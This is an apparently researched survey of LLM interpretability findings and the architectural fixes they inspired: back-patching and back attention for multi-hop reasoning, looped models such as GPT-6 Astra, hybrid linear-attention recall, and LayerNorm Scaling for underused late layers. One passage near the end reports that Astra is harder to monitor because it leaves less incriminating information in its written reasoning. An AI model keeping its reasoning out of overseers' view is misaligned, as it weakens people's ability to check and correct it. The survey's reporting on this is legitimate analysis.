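Biran and colleagues built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and tested six LLaMA and Pythia models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. A correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined two facts, because it might have guessed a famous name or associated the song with Yoko Ono. They therefore discarded any question that the model could still answer with part of it removed, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and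 colleagues) uses a stricter filter, which excludes questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in the training data.

The relevant failures were cases where the model answered each step correctly on its own but got the combined question wrong. For example, it correctly named the performer of "Imagine" and the spouse of John Lennon, but not the spouse of the performer of "Imagine".

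Biran and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes to find where each answer appears. It copies a vector from the question into a second prompt, which lists short descriptions of people, places and companies and ends with a placeholder. If the model then describes John Lennon, the vector presumably encoded him. The method can detect a name in layers where the logit lens doesn't yet show it.

"John Lennon" was readable at the position of "Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in the early layers. "Yoko Ono" appeared at the last position, on average several layers later. Other tests, such as blocking attention from the last position to "Imagine", suggested that the information moves between the two positions in the middle layers.

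Biran and colleagues inferred that the second lookup has to rely on later layers, which may not store the fact it needs. Suppose only the early layers store who Lennon's spouse is. If the model identifies "John Lennon" after those layers have run, it contains the fact but can't use it in that forward pass.

### Back-patching

To test this idea, Biran and colleagues gave the early layers a second chance:

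1. Run the model on the question and save the vector at the position of "Imagine" from a later layer, say layer 15.
2. Run the same question again, and at an earlier layer, say layer 5, overwrite the vector at that position with the saved one.
3. Let the rest of the pass continue as usual and read the answer.

Layers 6 to 15 now process the vector again, with "John Lennon" already in it. This *back-patching* needs no training or new parameters. One can also apply it at the last position of the prompt.

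The table shows the average layer at which the intermediate answer first became readable, and the share of failed questions that the model answered correctly with back-patching.

| Model | Layers | First readable, correct answers | First readable, failures | Recovered at "Imagine" | Recovered at last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
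| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

Biran and colleagues tried many pairs of layers for each failed question and counted the question as recovered if at least one pair produced the right answer. They had to know the answer to tell which pair had worked, so the recovery rate of 32% to 66% isn't the accuracy of any method that one could run.

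A 32-layer model has $32 \times 31 / 2 = 496$ pairs in which the vector moves to an earlier layer. If each pair had a probability $p$ of producing the right answer by luck, and the pairs were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - (1-p)^{496}.$$

With $p = 0.1\%$, this is 39%, about what back-patching at "Imagine" achieved in LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 8B. The 80-layer model has 3,160 pairs, so the same $p$ would give 96%.

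This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has measured $p$ and neighbouring pairs of layers make nearly the same change, so they tend to succeed together. Lucky successes are still plausible, since a model that knows both facts may already rank "Yoko Ono" second, and almost any disturbance of the right size could then put it first. The main results lack two useful checks. The first is a placebo control, which would make the same number of patches with vectors from unrelated questions or with noise of the same length. The second would choose one pair of layers on half of the questions and test it on the other half.

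Back-patching also kept 100% of the originally correct answers under the same generous rule, which counts an answer as kept if it stays correct for at least one pair of layers.

Some evidence does favour the explanation. Patching at "Imagine" worked mostly when the vector came from the lower layers, where the first lookup happens, and never when it was patched into the highest layers. But patching into the highest layers would fail under almost any explanation, because the last position has already received the relevant information from "Imagine" by then. In the Dallas example, too, copying a vector at the city's position had no effect from layer 25 on.

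The timing fits this explanation less well. If late arrival caused the failures, the intermediate answer, such as "John Lennon", should appear in later layers when the model fails. It clearly did in three models, but in LLaMA 2 7B the difference was only 0.2 layers, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the intermediate answer appeared slightly earlier in the failures. Pythia 6.9B also had the highest recovery rate, so although back-patching may well help that model, correcting lateness can't be the whole reason.

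Biran and colleagues write that this technique is "not a practical inference method", because only some pairs of layers work and nobody knows in advance which. They expect chain of thought, in which the model writes out its steps, to be far more effective for getting correct answers.

### When the final answer appears first

The account assumes that models compute the intermediate answer before the final one. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions with up to four steps, using Patchscopes on GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B.

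On four-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last position at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer became readable at the subject's position, at layer 5.6. On two-step questions, the averages were in the expected order, with the intermediate answer at layer 4.6 and the final answer at layer 10.1. The final answer still came first in 37% of the two-step questions where both were readable, and this share rose to 46% for three steps and 70% for four. GPT-J's averages didn't show the reversal.

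Liu and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because a model recalls many related facts in parallel, including likely final answers triggered by the question's wording, and attention in the deeper layers then selects among them. A strict sequence, in which each lookup waits for the previous one, can't produce the pattern.

However, the reversal may partly come from Patchscopes. Like Biran and colleagues, Liu and colleagues insert each vector into each layer of the second prompt in turn and sample three descriptions per layer. For a 32-layer model, that makes 96 descriptions per vector, and a single mention of the right name counts as a success. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that vectors from low layers can yield random text, which often contains common names such as those of countries. When they discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the question, the final answer still came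 first on four-step questions, but by only 0.2 layers (or 0.8 with a different version of the filter). It would help to know how often Patchscopes produces an equally common name unrelated to the question.

An early answer can also be readable even if the model makes little use of it. Liu and colleagues replaced single activations in an ordinary run with activations from a run in which they had corrupted the subject. In GPT-J, replacing low-layer activations had a larger effect at the end of the prompt than at the subject. In Llama 3, it had a much smaller effect at the end of the prompt than at the subject. So Llama 3, the model with the clearest reversal, seems to depend little on the early signal, and its correct answers may still come mainly from a chain of lookups that starts at the subject.

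Liu and colleagues suggest that back-patching works by raising the chance that the early layers recall the final answer directly, rather than by compensating for a lookup that started too late. Both explanations predict that back-patching will sometimes work, so we can't use its success to choose between them.

### A successful repair does not identify the cause

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (November 2026) shows this problem in a much more tightly controlled setting. Each "skill" in its experiments consists of 20 learned input vectors placed before the input of an otherwise unchanged model. One skill, for instance, shifts a string of digits to the left, and another swaps neighbouring digits. The skills work well individually. When the model had to apply two in one call, average accuracy was at most 7.6%, but it was between 88% and 100% when the model wrote out the result of the first skill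 and received it as input for the second.

The researchers then transplanted activations from working runs into failing ones. Accuracy rose by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases. In 18 of those, it was also higher than with a transplant from a run with the wrong skill, a kind of placebo control that back-patching lacks.

Even so, they couldn't find out why composition normally fails. No single place in the model or small group of attention heads explained the failures, and steering restored none of the cases. A transplant can supply a missing result regardless of why it was missing. The paper concludes that restoring a behaviour doesn't show that the natural failure follows the same pathway.

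The logical point still applies to back-patching, although the digit skills are very different from facts about musicians and the models had at most 7 billion parameters. If back-patching produces the correct answer, "Yoko Ono", that shows another pass through some layers was sufficient. The original error may have come from the first step's result arriving too late, competition with another name, or a weak memory of the fact.

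### Back Attention

In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) argue that the main problem is competition from other answers. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is" (correct answer "Leopold"). On 568 questions about people, the model preferred the correct answer 52% of the time, the intermediate answer (here "Maria") 42% of the time, and the spouse of the person named first 5% of the time.

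A language model reads from left to right, so its computation at the word "mother" cannot take into account the later word "spouse". It computes the answer to "Mozart's mother", and by the upper layers the vector at that position strongly favours "Maria". In the failed cases, the last position copies this vector at around layer 28. The remaining layers do raise the score of "Leopold", but the copied vector raises "Maria" even more. Yu and colleagues regard this as partial support for the idea that the second step starts too late, though the late layers do contain some of the required knowledge.

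Their fix lets a low layer read from higher ones. The model first runs as usual. An added attention module then takes queries from the low layer and keys and values from the layers above it:

$$B = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(h_s W^q)(h_t W^k)^\top}{\sqrt{d'}}\right) h_t W^v W^o.$$

$h_s$ stands for the vectors at the low layer, $h_t$ for those at the higher layers, and $d'$ for the width of the queries. The model adds $B$ to the low layer's input and runs again. The module learns which layers and positions to read, whereas back-patching requires someone to choose them using the known answer. In the Mozart example, the module learned to read the word "mother" from layers 27 to 30 into the last position at layer 6, as intended.

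Yu and colleagues froze four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained only the added module. On questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 11.5% to 47.8%, and the other three models' accuracy rose from 6–9% to 37–43%. Accuracy also rose on four other sets of arithmetic and reasoning questions.

The comparison has a serious gap, though, because only the modified models were trained on these tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning might have produced much of the gain. On StrategyQA, for instance, where every answer is yes or no, Llama 3 rose from 65% to 86%. Training a module of the same size that reads only from its own layer, with the same second pass, would isolate the effect of reading from higher layers.

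A test with the older LLaMA 7B model gives some evidence that the module's low position matters. Accuracy on sums of three numbers rose from 67% without the module to 93% with it at layer 6, then declined steadily as the module moved higher. But a module placed higher also repeats fewer layers, so the decline could be due to less additional computation.

Yu and colleagues also trained tiny transformers from scratch on addition. A one-layer model reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer model 92.5%, and a one-layer model with back attention 93.8%, using 57% of the two-layer model's parameters. Back attention runs the single layer twice, so the fair comparison for computation is with the two-layer model, which it beats by only 1.3 points. In this test, the benefit of back attention is that it saves parameters.

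### Looped models and extra depth

A *looped transformer*, also called a recurrent-depth model, builds the repetition into the architecture. It feeds the output of a block of layers back through the same block before predicting the next token. The loop runs at every position in every text, and the model is trained with it, so the layers can learn to process their own output.

If Biran and colleagues are right, an ordinary model may have to store many facts twice to answer two-step questions, once in the layers that do the first lookup and again in the layers that do the second. A looped model could store them once, because the layers that find John Lennon run again with Lennon in their input.

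But looping also adds computation, so any test of it has to separate the effect of the extra computation from the effect of feeding late results back to early layers. A model with 8 layers that run four times does about as much computation per token as a 32-layer model. According to *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Google's 2025 paper *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* found that a model with $k$ layers run $L$ times came close to an ordinary model with $k \times L$ layers on many reasoning tasks. Looping therefore gives most of the benefit of additional depth with far fewer parameters. If it also corrected a specific fault in the order of the lookups, we would expect a looped model to beat an ordinary model with the same computation, and this result doesn't show that.

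Depth seems to limit latent reasoning. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two, three or four steps. The number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of steps, while the amount of training data needed grew exponentially. Ordering the examples from easy to hard reduced the data requirement but did not remove it. Feeding late-layer results back to early layers can provide the extra depth, but the model would still need the extra training data.

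Training also matters in models that already have enough layers. Balesni and colleagues, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without writing out the steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one from ordinary training. The number of layers was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference by itself. Fine-tuning may store new facts where a second lookup can't reach them, or may not store them robustly enough.

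### How far newer models get without writing

An architectural fix is less urgent if larger and better-trained models learn to answer two-step questions without one. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Ryan Greenblatt, January 2026) tested this with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", which models had to answer immediately. The questions combine facts that are unlikely to appear together, and guessing the most common answer scores below 5%.

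| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance. Accuracy would have fallen less if each additional step carried the same risk of error. Gemini 3 Pro kept 57% of its accuracy from two steps to three, and at that rate it would have answered about 19% of the four-step questions correctly. A limit on depth would explain the steeper drop, although the longer questions also use somewhat different facts.

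Another of Greenblatt's results suggests that many failures have a different cause. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with *filler tokens*, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without them, Gemini scored 46% on two steps and 18% on three, and Opus scored 17% and 5%. Filler gives the model more positions to work in, but doesn't lengthen the path from the question to the answer, because each position still has the same number of layers. The model therefore had enough layers to answer the additional questions all along. (Gemini doesn't allow users to turn off its reasoning, so there is a small chance that it sometimes reasoned out of sight. This doubt doesn't apply to Opus.)

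Chaining steps is much easier when the model doesn't have to recall the facts. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table for each step, such as a list of Nobel laureates by year. With the tables and the question repeated, it answered all the two- and three-step questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step ones. This fits Biran and colleagues' account, since attention can look up facts in the prompt at many layers, whereas a fact stored in the weights may be available only in certain layers. But recall is difficult even without a chain. Models were better at adding up several independent facts than at following a chain of the same length, though the gap was smaller than Greenblatt had expected.

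OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, goes further. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, at least 20 times each. The models had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens. In one series, the models had to name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The prompts identified the inventor as the person a city's airport is named after, and each version described the city less directly than the one before.

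| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As above, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" | 62% | 4% |
| As above, but "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The test is small and informal, but the differences are large.

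*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) supports this with a broader set of tasks. On a lookup task with up to ten steps, Astra scored 100% and the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 63%. The paper also estimates that Astra, without written reasoning, succeeds half the time on tasks that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes, up from 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. That estimate is shaky because Astra did so well on many of the available tests that the researchers added ten imaginary, harder ones and assumed it would fail them all. Astra still does poorly on some real puzzles, scoring 31% on sudoku and 15% on the number puzzle KenKen.

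### Did looping make the difference?

Part of this improvement may come from a loop in Astra's architecture. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that the model uses recurrent depth. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, looped transformers* treats the architectural details as rumours. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*).

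That is surprisingly little extra depth for such a large improvement. GPT-4 answered fewer than a tenth of Greenblatt's two-step questions. If the number of possible steps grew only in proportion to depth, a model at most twice as deep should not manage four or five steps. Subramani hypothesizes that looping helps because it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, and because a returning vector carries much more information than one written token. Biran and colleagues gave nearly the same reason for back-patching.

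It remains a hypothesis. Astra and Sol may differ in size, training data and much else, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more capable model, not to recurrence. Greenblatt's results also show large gains from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, months before Astra. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to train a looped and an unlooped model on the same data with the same total computation, then compare them on two-step questions for which both models know each separate fact.

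### Written reasoning as the easier route

For most uses, a model doesn't need any of these fixes, because it can write "John Lennon" first and then answer a question about one fact. The two-call results with digit skills show how much this can help. No comparable result exists for back-patching, which corrected at most two thirds of the failures even when researchers could choose the layers after seeing the results.

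The practical argument for latent reasoning is that written steps take time and computing power. But written steps also leave a record that people can check. The reports about Astra alarmed safety researchers because a model that does more of its reasoning internally leaves less of that record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. This doesn't show that a loop caused the change, but a fix that made written steps unnecessary would make the model harder to monitor even if it worked perfectly.

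Scale and better training have mostly shifted the fault to harder questions rather than removed it. GPT-4 failed at two-step questions in 2023 and Gemini 3 Pro still struggled with them, whereas Astra fails only on longer chains or rarer facts. Astra's accuracy on the Belgrade question, for example, falls from 100% to 20% when the city is identified through Einstein's birthplace. Redesigning a model in 2024 to answer two-step questions would have given it an advantage that ordinary progress soon reduced and that written reasoning made unnecessary in most applications. Looping is justified only if it improves results at equal computation, and the fault in the 2024 models can't establish that it does.

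## Fixes built in before training: recall without attention, and late layers that do little

The fifth premise, that a fix beats simpler alternatives and works on other models, is most expensive to test when the fix is architectural. Two findings have corresponding fixes in large released models. The findings are that models without attention are bad at recalling earlier text and that the later layers of deep transformers seem to contribute little.

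### How a transformer recalls earlier text

If a text mentions "Tim Rice" and later "Tim", a transformer will usually predict "Rice" next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) attributes this ability to *induction heads*, a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. The first head adds information about the previous token to each position, so the vector at "Rice" also encodes that "Tim" came before it. At the second "Tim", the head in the later layer looks for a position that follows an earlier "Tim", finds "Rice" and copies it to the output. The paper argues that these heads also play a major role in a model's general ability to pick up patterns from its prompt (in-context learning).

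*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a later ablation that supports this for simple patterns. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on made-up token sequences, and made a 3-billion-parameter model perform much worse. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect.

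*Associative recall* turns the skill into a test. The input lists pairs of keys and values, then repeats the keys in a different order:

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 → A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

The correct answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Attention handles this easily because it caches separate keys and values for every token, but each new token then takes more computation as the text gets longer.

### Why a fixed-size memory loses pairs

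Many cheaper designs compress everything so far into a *state* of fixed size. In its simplest form, *linear attention* stores each pair by multiplying the value vector $v_i$ by the key vector $k_i$ and adding the result to a matrix $S$. To look up a key, the model multiplies the matrix by it. If all keys have length one, the result after $n$ pairs is

$$S k_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,(k_i^\top k_j) = v_j + \sum_{i \ne j} (k_i^\top k_j)\, v_i.$$

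The first term is the right value and the second is interference from the other pairs. The interference vanishes only if all the keys are perpendicular, and $d$ dimensions allow at most $d$ perpendicular keys. With $n$ random keys, the squared length of the interference is on average $(n-1)/d$ times that of the value. With 64 dimensions, this ratio is 11% for 8 pairs and 100% for 65.

*Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) reports how recall declines in practice. The table shows the accuracy of two small models that differ in how a gate combines their outputs. Keys and values came from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens.

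| State size | 256 pairs | 512 pairs | 768 pairs | 1,024 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 272 kB | 99.9% | 95.5% | 78.2% | 57.2% |
| 1,066 kB | 99.7% | 86.4% | 56.7% | 33.5% |

These models fail long before they reach the capacity limit that any fixed-size state has. Storing 1,024 pairs from this vocabulary takes about 3.3 kB, just over 1% of the smaller state. The model with the smaller state also did better. How a model writes to and reads from its state therefore matters at least as much as the state's size.

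### Tracing a quality gap to recall

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) measured how much this weakness matters in ordinary text. They trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same data. Some were transformers, and most of the others were *gated convolutions*, a popular alternative at the time. Like attention, a convolution takes a weighted sum over earlier positions, but its weights depend only on how far back each position is. The distance between the two mentions of "Tim" differs from text to text, so such a layer has to handle every possible distance.

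To find the tokens that require recall, Arora and colleagues looked for pairs of neighbouring tokens that had already appeared in the same text but were rare in the training data. The second token of such a pair counts as a recall token. Only 6.4% of tokens qualify, yet Arora and colleagues attribute 82% of the gap between gated convolutions and transformers to them. They calculated the share as

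$$\frac{0.064 \times \ln\left(P^{\text{recall}}_{\text{conv}} / P^{\text{recall}}_{\text{attn}}\right)}{\ln\left(P_{\text{conv}} / P_{\text{attn}}\right)},$$

where $P$ is perplexity. For H3, a gated convolution with 168 million parameters, perplexity was 6.75 on recall tokens and 12.06 overall, compared with 2.16 and 11.01 for a transformer. This gives $0.064 \times 1.14 / 0.091 \approx 80\%$.

The 82% is an average over very different models, and some of the individual percentages don't match the perplexities printed beside them. For the 358-million-parameter Hyena model, the paper gives 98%, but the perplexities imply about 65%. Recomputing the share for the six gated models in the main results, and capping values at 100%, gives an average of 84%, close to the reported 82%. This figure applies only to models with gates, since recall explained about 40% of the gap for plain convolutions.

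The size of the effect was surprising because gated convolutions had solved associative recall perfectly in earlier tests. Those tests required models to recall one value per input and used fewer than 50 different tokens. Arora and colleagues required many values per input and used 8,192 different tokens. In their test, two-layer transformers solved the task at every length up to 512 tokens with vectors of 64 numbers. Gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when their vectors had at least as many numbers as the text had tokens.

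Theoretical results support this. Arora and colleagues proved that attention can solve the task with a fixed number of parameters, regardless of the text's length, while their best solution with fixed convolution weights needs more parameters as the text gets longer. That doesn't rule out a better solution, but *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) later showed that, with compactly encoded tokens, fixed weights require more layers as the vocabulary grows, whereas attention doesn't.

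### Adding attention only where recall needs it

If recall is the problem, attention should help mainly at tokens that repeat. Arora and colleagues tested this by adding three attention layers to a convolutional model. The layers worked on tokens that had already appeared in the text in one version, and on random tokens in a control version. The table shows perplexity for models with about 360 million parameters.

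| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Convolutions only | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
| Attention at random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 | 13.62 |
| Attention at repeated tokens | 9.54 | 2.35 | 10.50 |
| Attention at tokens the model selects | 9.59 | 2.61 | 10.58 |
| Attention at all tokens | 8.59 | 1.95 | 8.91 |

Attention at repeated tokens closed nearly the whole gap, while attention at random tokens made the model worse. In models half this size, attention at random tokens lowered perplexity on recall tokens from 8.7 to 5.3, but attention at repeated tokens lowered it to 2.7. DoLa and back-patching lack this kind of evidence, in which the diagnosis predicts where the fix will work and where it won't.

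In the last row, the model with full attention in three layers beat the transformer while using 18% less computation. Most of its advantage was on tokens that don't require recall, so something other than recall must make the mixture better, but *Zoology* doesn't identify it.

### Hybrid models since 2025

Current designs combine three remedies. One is a *short convolution*, which mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it and can do the job of the first head in an induction circuit. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, mentions short convolutions in Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab.

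The second remedy makes updates to the state depend on the input. The *delta rule* first reads out what the state already returns for a new key and then writes only the correction:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top.$$

With $\beta_t = 1$, looking up $k_t$ afterwards returns exactly $v_t$, whereas simple linear attention would return the sum of the old and new values. Gated DeltaNet adds a *forget gate*, which shrinks the old state before each update. Moonshot AI's Kimi Delta Attention makes this gate more fine-grained, which according to *Kimi Linear* uses the limited memory more effectively.

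The third remedy is to keep full attention in some layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists several released models that do this, and Raschka describes the same arrangement in Moonshot's newest models.

| Model | Layers with a fixed-size state | Layers with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Zamba2 7B | 68 | 13, with shared weights |
| Kimi Linear 48B | about three quarters | about a quarter |
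| Qwen3.5 | three quarters | a quarter |
| Kimi K3 | 69 | 24 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 | 24, each limited to 2,048 selected tokens |

Moonshot reports that Kimi Linear outperformed full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open model at the time, so hybrids can work even at that scale. K3.1 Pro, released in November, is closest to the idea in *Zoology*, since its attention layers use a learned selection of tokens. (In *Zoology* the selection decides which tokens get to look back, and in K3.1 Pro which earlier tokens they can see.)

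Relying on a few layers for recall can leave it vulnerable to later training. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a hybrid on written reasoning can damage its long-distance recall. It cites evidence that this recall depends disproportionately on the attention layers, while recurrent layers can replace most of the others with little loss.

Part of the weakness of fixed-size states also comes from training. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) changed the training of four such models to encourage recall. All four then did better than a transformer with ordinary training, by 0.03 to 0.15 nats, on recall tokens at least 512 tokens from the earlier mention, but they still did worse at shorter distances. A transformer given the same modified training also improved and stayed ahead of them on the distant tokens, so the change weakens the case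 for attention but doesn't eliminate it.

### How much interpretability contributed

The history of hybrid models supports a weaker claim than that of Orgad and colleagues, who cite induction heads as an example of interpretability shaping an architecture. Arora and colleagues found the recall gap by sorting predictions according to the text, which requires no access to a model's internals. Research on induction heads gave them a reason to think that recall mattered, and had already helped establish associative recall as a test for new designs. But hybrids with full attention existed before *Zoology* explained why they worked.

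The account of induction heads also does not predict the usual three-to-one ratio of layers in hybrid models. A circuit with two heads needs attention in at most two layers, not 24. Developers use hybrids mainly to process long texts with less compute, and they chose to keep some attention layers.

Interpretability may be more useful for the next round of changes. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) traced recall in hybrid models and found that the linear-attention layers contribute to it. Early ones re-encode which token is at each position, and others build the query that the attention layers then use. A developer who wants to remove linear-attention layers could use this to decide which ones to keep.

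### Late layers that add little

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts studied mainly Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They compared the norm of the vector each layer adds to the residual stream with the norm of the stream itself. This ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers.

They then skipped one layer at a time, but only up to a certain position in the text, and measured what changed at later positions. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had a large effect on those positions, but apart from some layers at the very top, skipping one in the second half had almost none. The model also didn't use more of its depth on problems that need more steps. When Csordás and colleagues predicted the activations of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 from those of the 1.5-billion-parameter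 version, each layer matched best with the one at the same relative depth. The larger model seems to spread similar computations over more layers.

Most of these measurements use only 10 to 20 problems at a time, but other work supports them. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that among models differing only in depth, from 12 to 32 layers, the deeper ones used their layers less well. Csordás and colleagues also cite a study in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU but a larger effect on maths.

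Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, removed layers one at a time from DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA2-13B. Removing almost any layer beyond the 18th barely changed the MMLU score. This alone is weak evidence that late layers do little, because of self-repair.

### The explanation by normalisation

Sun, Song and colleagues blame *Pre-LN*, the usual arrangement in which each module rescales its input to a standard length before using it. The module's output then has roughly the same length at every depth, but the residual stream keeps growing. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple version of the argument. If every layer adds an independent vector of length one, the squared lengths add up, so after $L$ layers the stream has an expected squared length of

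$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h_1 + \dots + h_L \rVert^2\,\right] = L.$$

After $L$ layers, the stream has length $\sqrt{L}$, and the next layer adds a vector of length 1. This vector is half as long as the stream after four layers and an eighth as long after 64.

A controlled comparison supports the link to normalisation. Sun, Song and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter models, one with Pre-LN and one with *Post-LN*, an older arrangement that rescales the stream itself after each addition. Removing most layers after the first did little damage to the Pre-LN model, whereas in the Post-LN model only the early layers could be removed without much damage.

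The same comparison casts doubt on the second premise, that the pattern does harm. The Post-LN model, whose late layers were useful, had a perplexity of 26.95, slightly worse than the Pre-LN model's 26.73. At 250 million parameters and above, Post-LN training failed completely.

### LayerNorm Scaling

The fix that Sun, Song and colleagues propose multiplies the rescaled input to each module by a number that shrinks with depth:

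$$\tilde h_\ell = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}}\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell).$$

*LayerNorm Scaling* reduces the input vectors to modules in layer 4 to half their usual length, and those in layer 16 to a quarter. It adds no parameters. The table compares its perplexity with that of ordinary Pre-LN and of scaled initialisation, an existing method that only shrinks some of the starting weights.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Pre-LN | Scaled initialisation | LayerNorm Scaling |
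|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 2.2B | 26.73 | 26.04 | 25.76 |
| 250M | 3.9B | 21.92 | 20.98 | 20.35 |
| 350M | 6.0B | 19.58 | not reported | 18.20 |
| 1B | 8.9B | 17.02 | not reported | 15.71 |

At the two sizes with all three results, scaled initialisation achieved 60% to 70% of the improvement. In a separate test with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, LayerNorm Scaling beat OLMo's version of scaled initialisation by a wider margin, with a perplexity of 17.3 compared with 19.3. In the largest test, which used a 7-billion-parameter model, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50. But that model was also trained on only 20 billion tokens, fewer than three per parameter, so the result comes from early in training.

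It isn't obvious why the method should make late layers more useful, since a smaller input tends to produce a smaller output. In the simple model above, a contribution at layer 64 would shrink from 1 to 1/8. The stream's length would also shrink, from 8 to about 2.2, but the layer's share would still fall from about 12% to 6%.

Sun, Song and colleagues argue that the stream in a real Pre-LN model can grow much faster than this, and that late layers then hardly respond to changes in their input. Their proof allows the variance to grow anywhere from linearly to exponentially, and exponential growth makes the outputs of late layers near-copies of their inputs. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives linear growth instead.

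Their measurements don't settle the matter. In the 12-layer model, the variance $\sigma^2$ at the last layer reached about 175 with Pre-LN and about 25 with LayerNorm Scaling. A module's response to a small change in the stream is proportional to $1/\sigma$ with Pre-LN and to $1/(\sqrt{\ell}\,\sigma)$ with the scaling. At the last layer, these factors are about 0.076 and 0.058, so that layer would respond less with the scaling than without it, unless its weights also changed.

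The weights may well have changed. In the trained 130-million-parameter model, removing late layers did more damage with LayerNorm Scaling than without it, as intended. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that the scaling did not improve the use of depth in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and that it concentrated computation in earlier layers. Starting with a shallow model and adding layers during training did help.

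LayerNorm Scaling does even worse in very deep models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports experiments on models with up to 512 layers, with the learning rate tuned separately for each method. LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary Pre-LN kept improving up to 256. The paper promotes a rival method, but this gave the researchers no reason to favour Pre-LN over LayerNorm Scaling. By contrast, *IMU-1* (2026), which describes a small language model that uses LayerNorm Scaling, suggests that the method may help more at greater depth.

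### Late layers as refinement

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model refines the probabilities of the next token, which may explain why late layers contribute little to later positions. In their experiments, late layers mattered about as much as early layers for predicting the *current* token, and the logit lens came steadily closer to the final prediction from the middle of the model on.

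They still consider this refinement wasteful, because most tasks depend only on the few most likely tokens. But refinement can change the answer in some cases. For example, LLaMA-7B's predictions for names kept changing into the last few layers.

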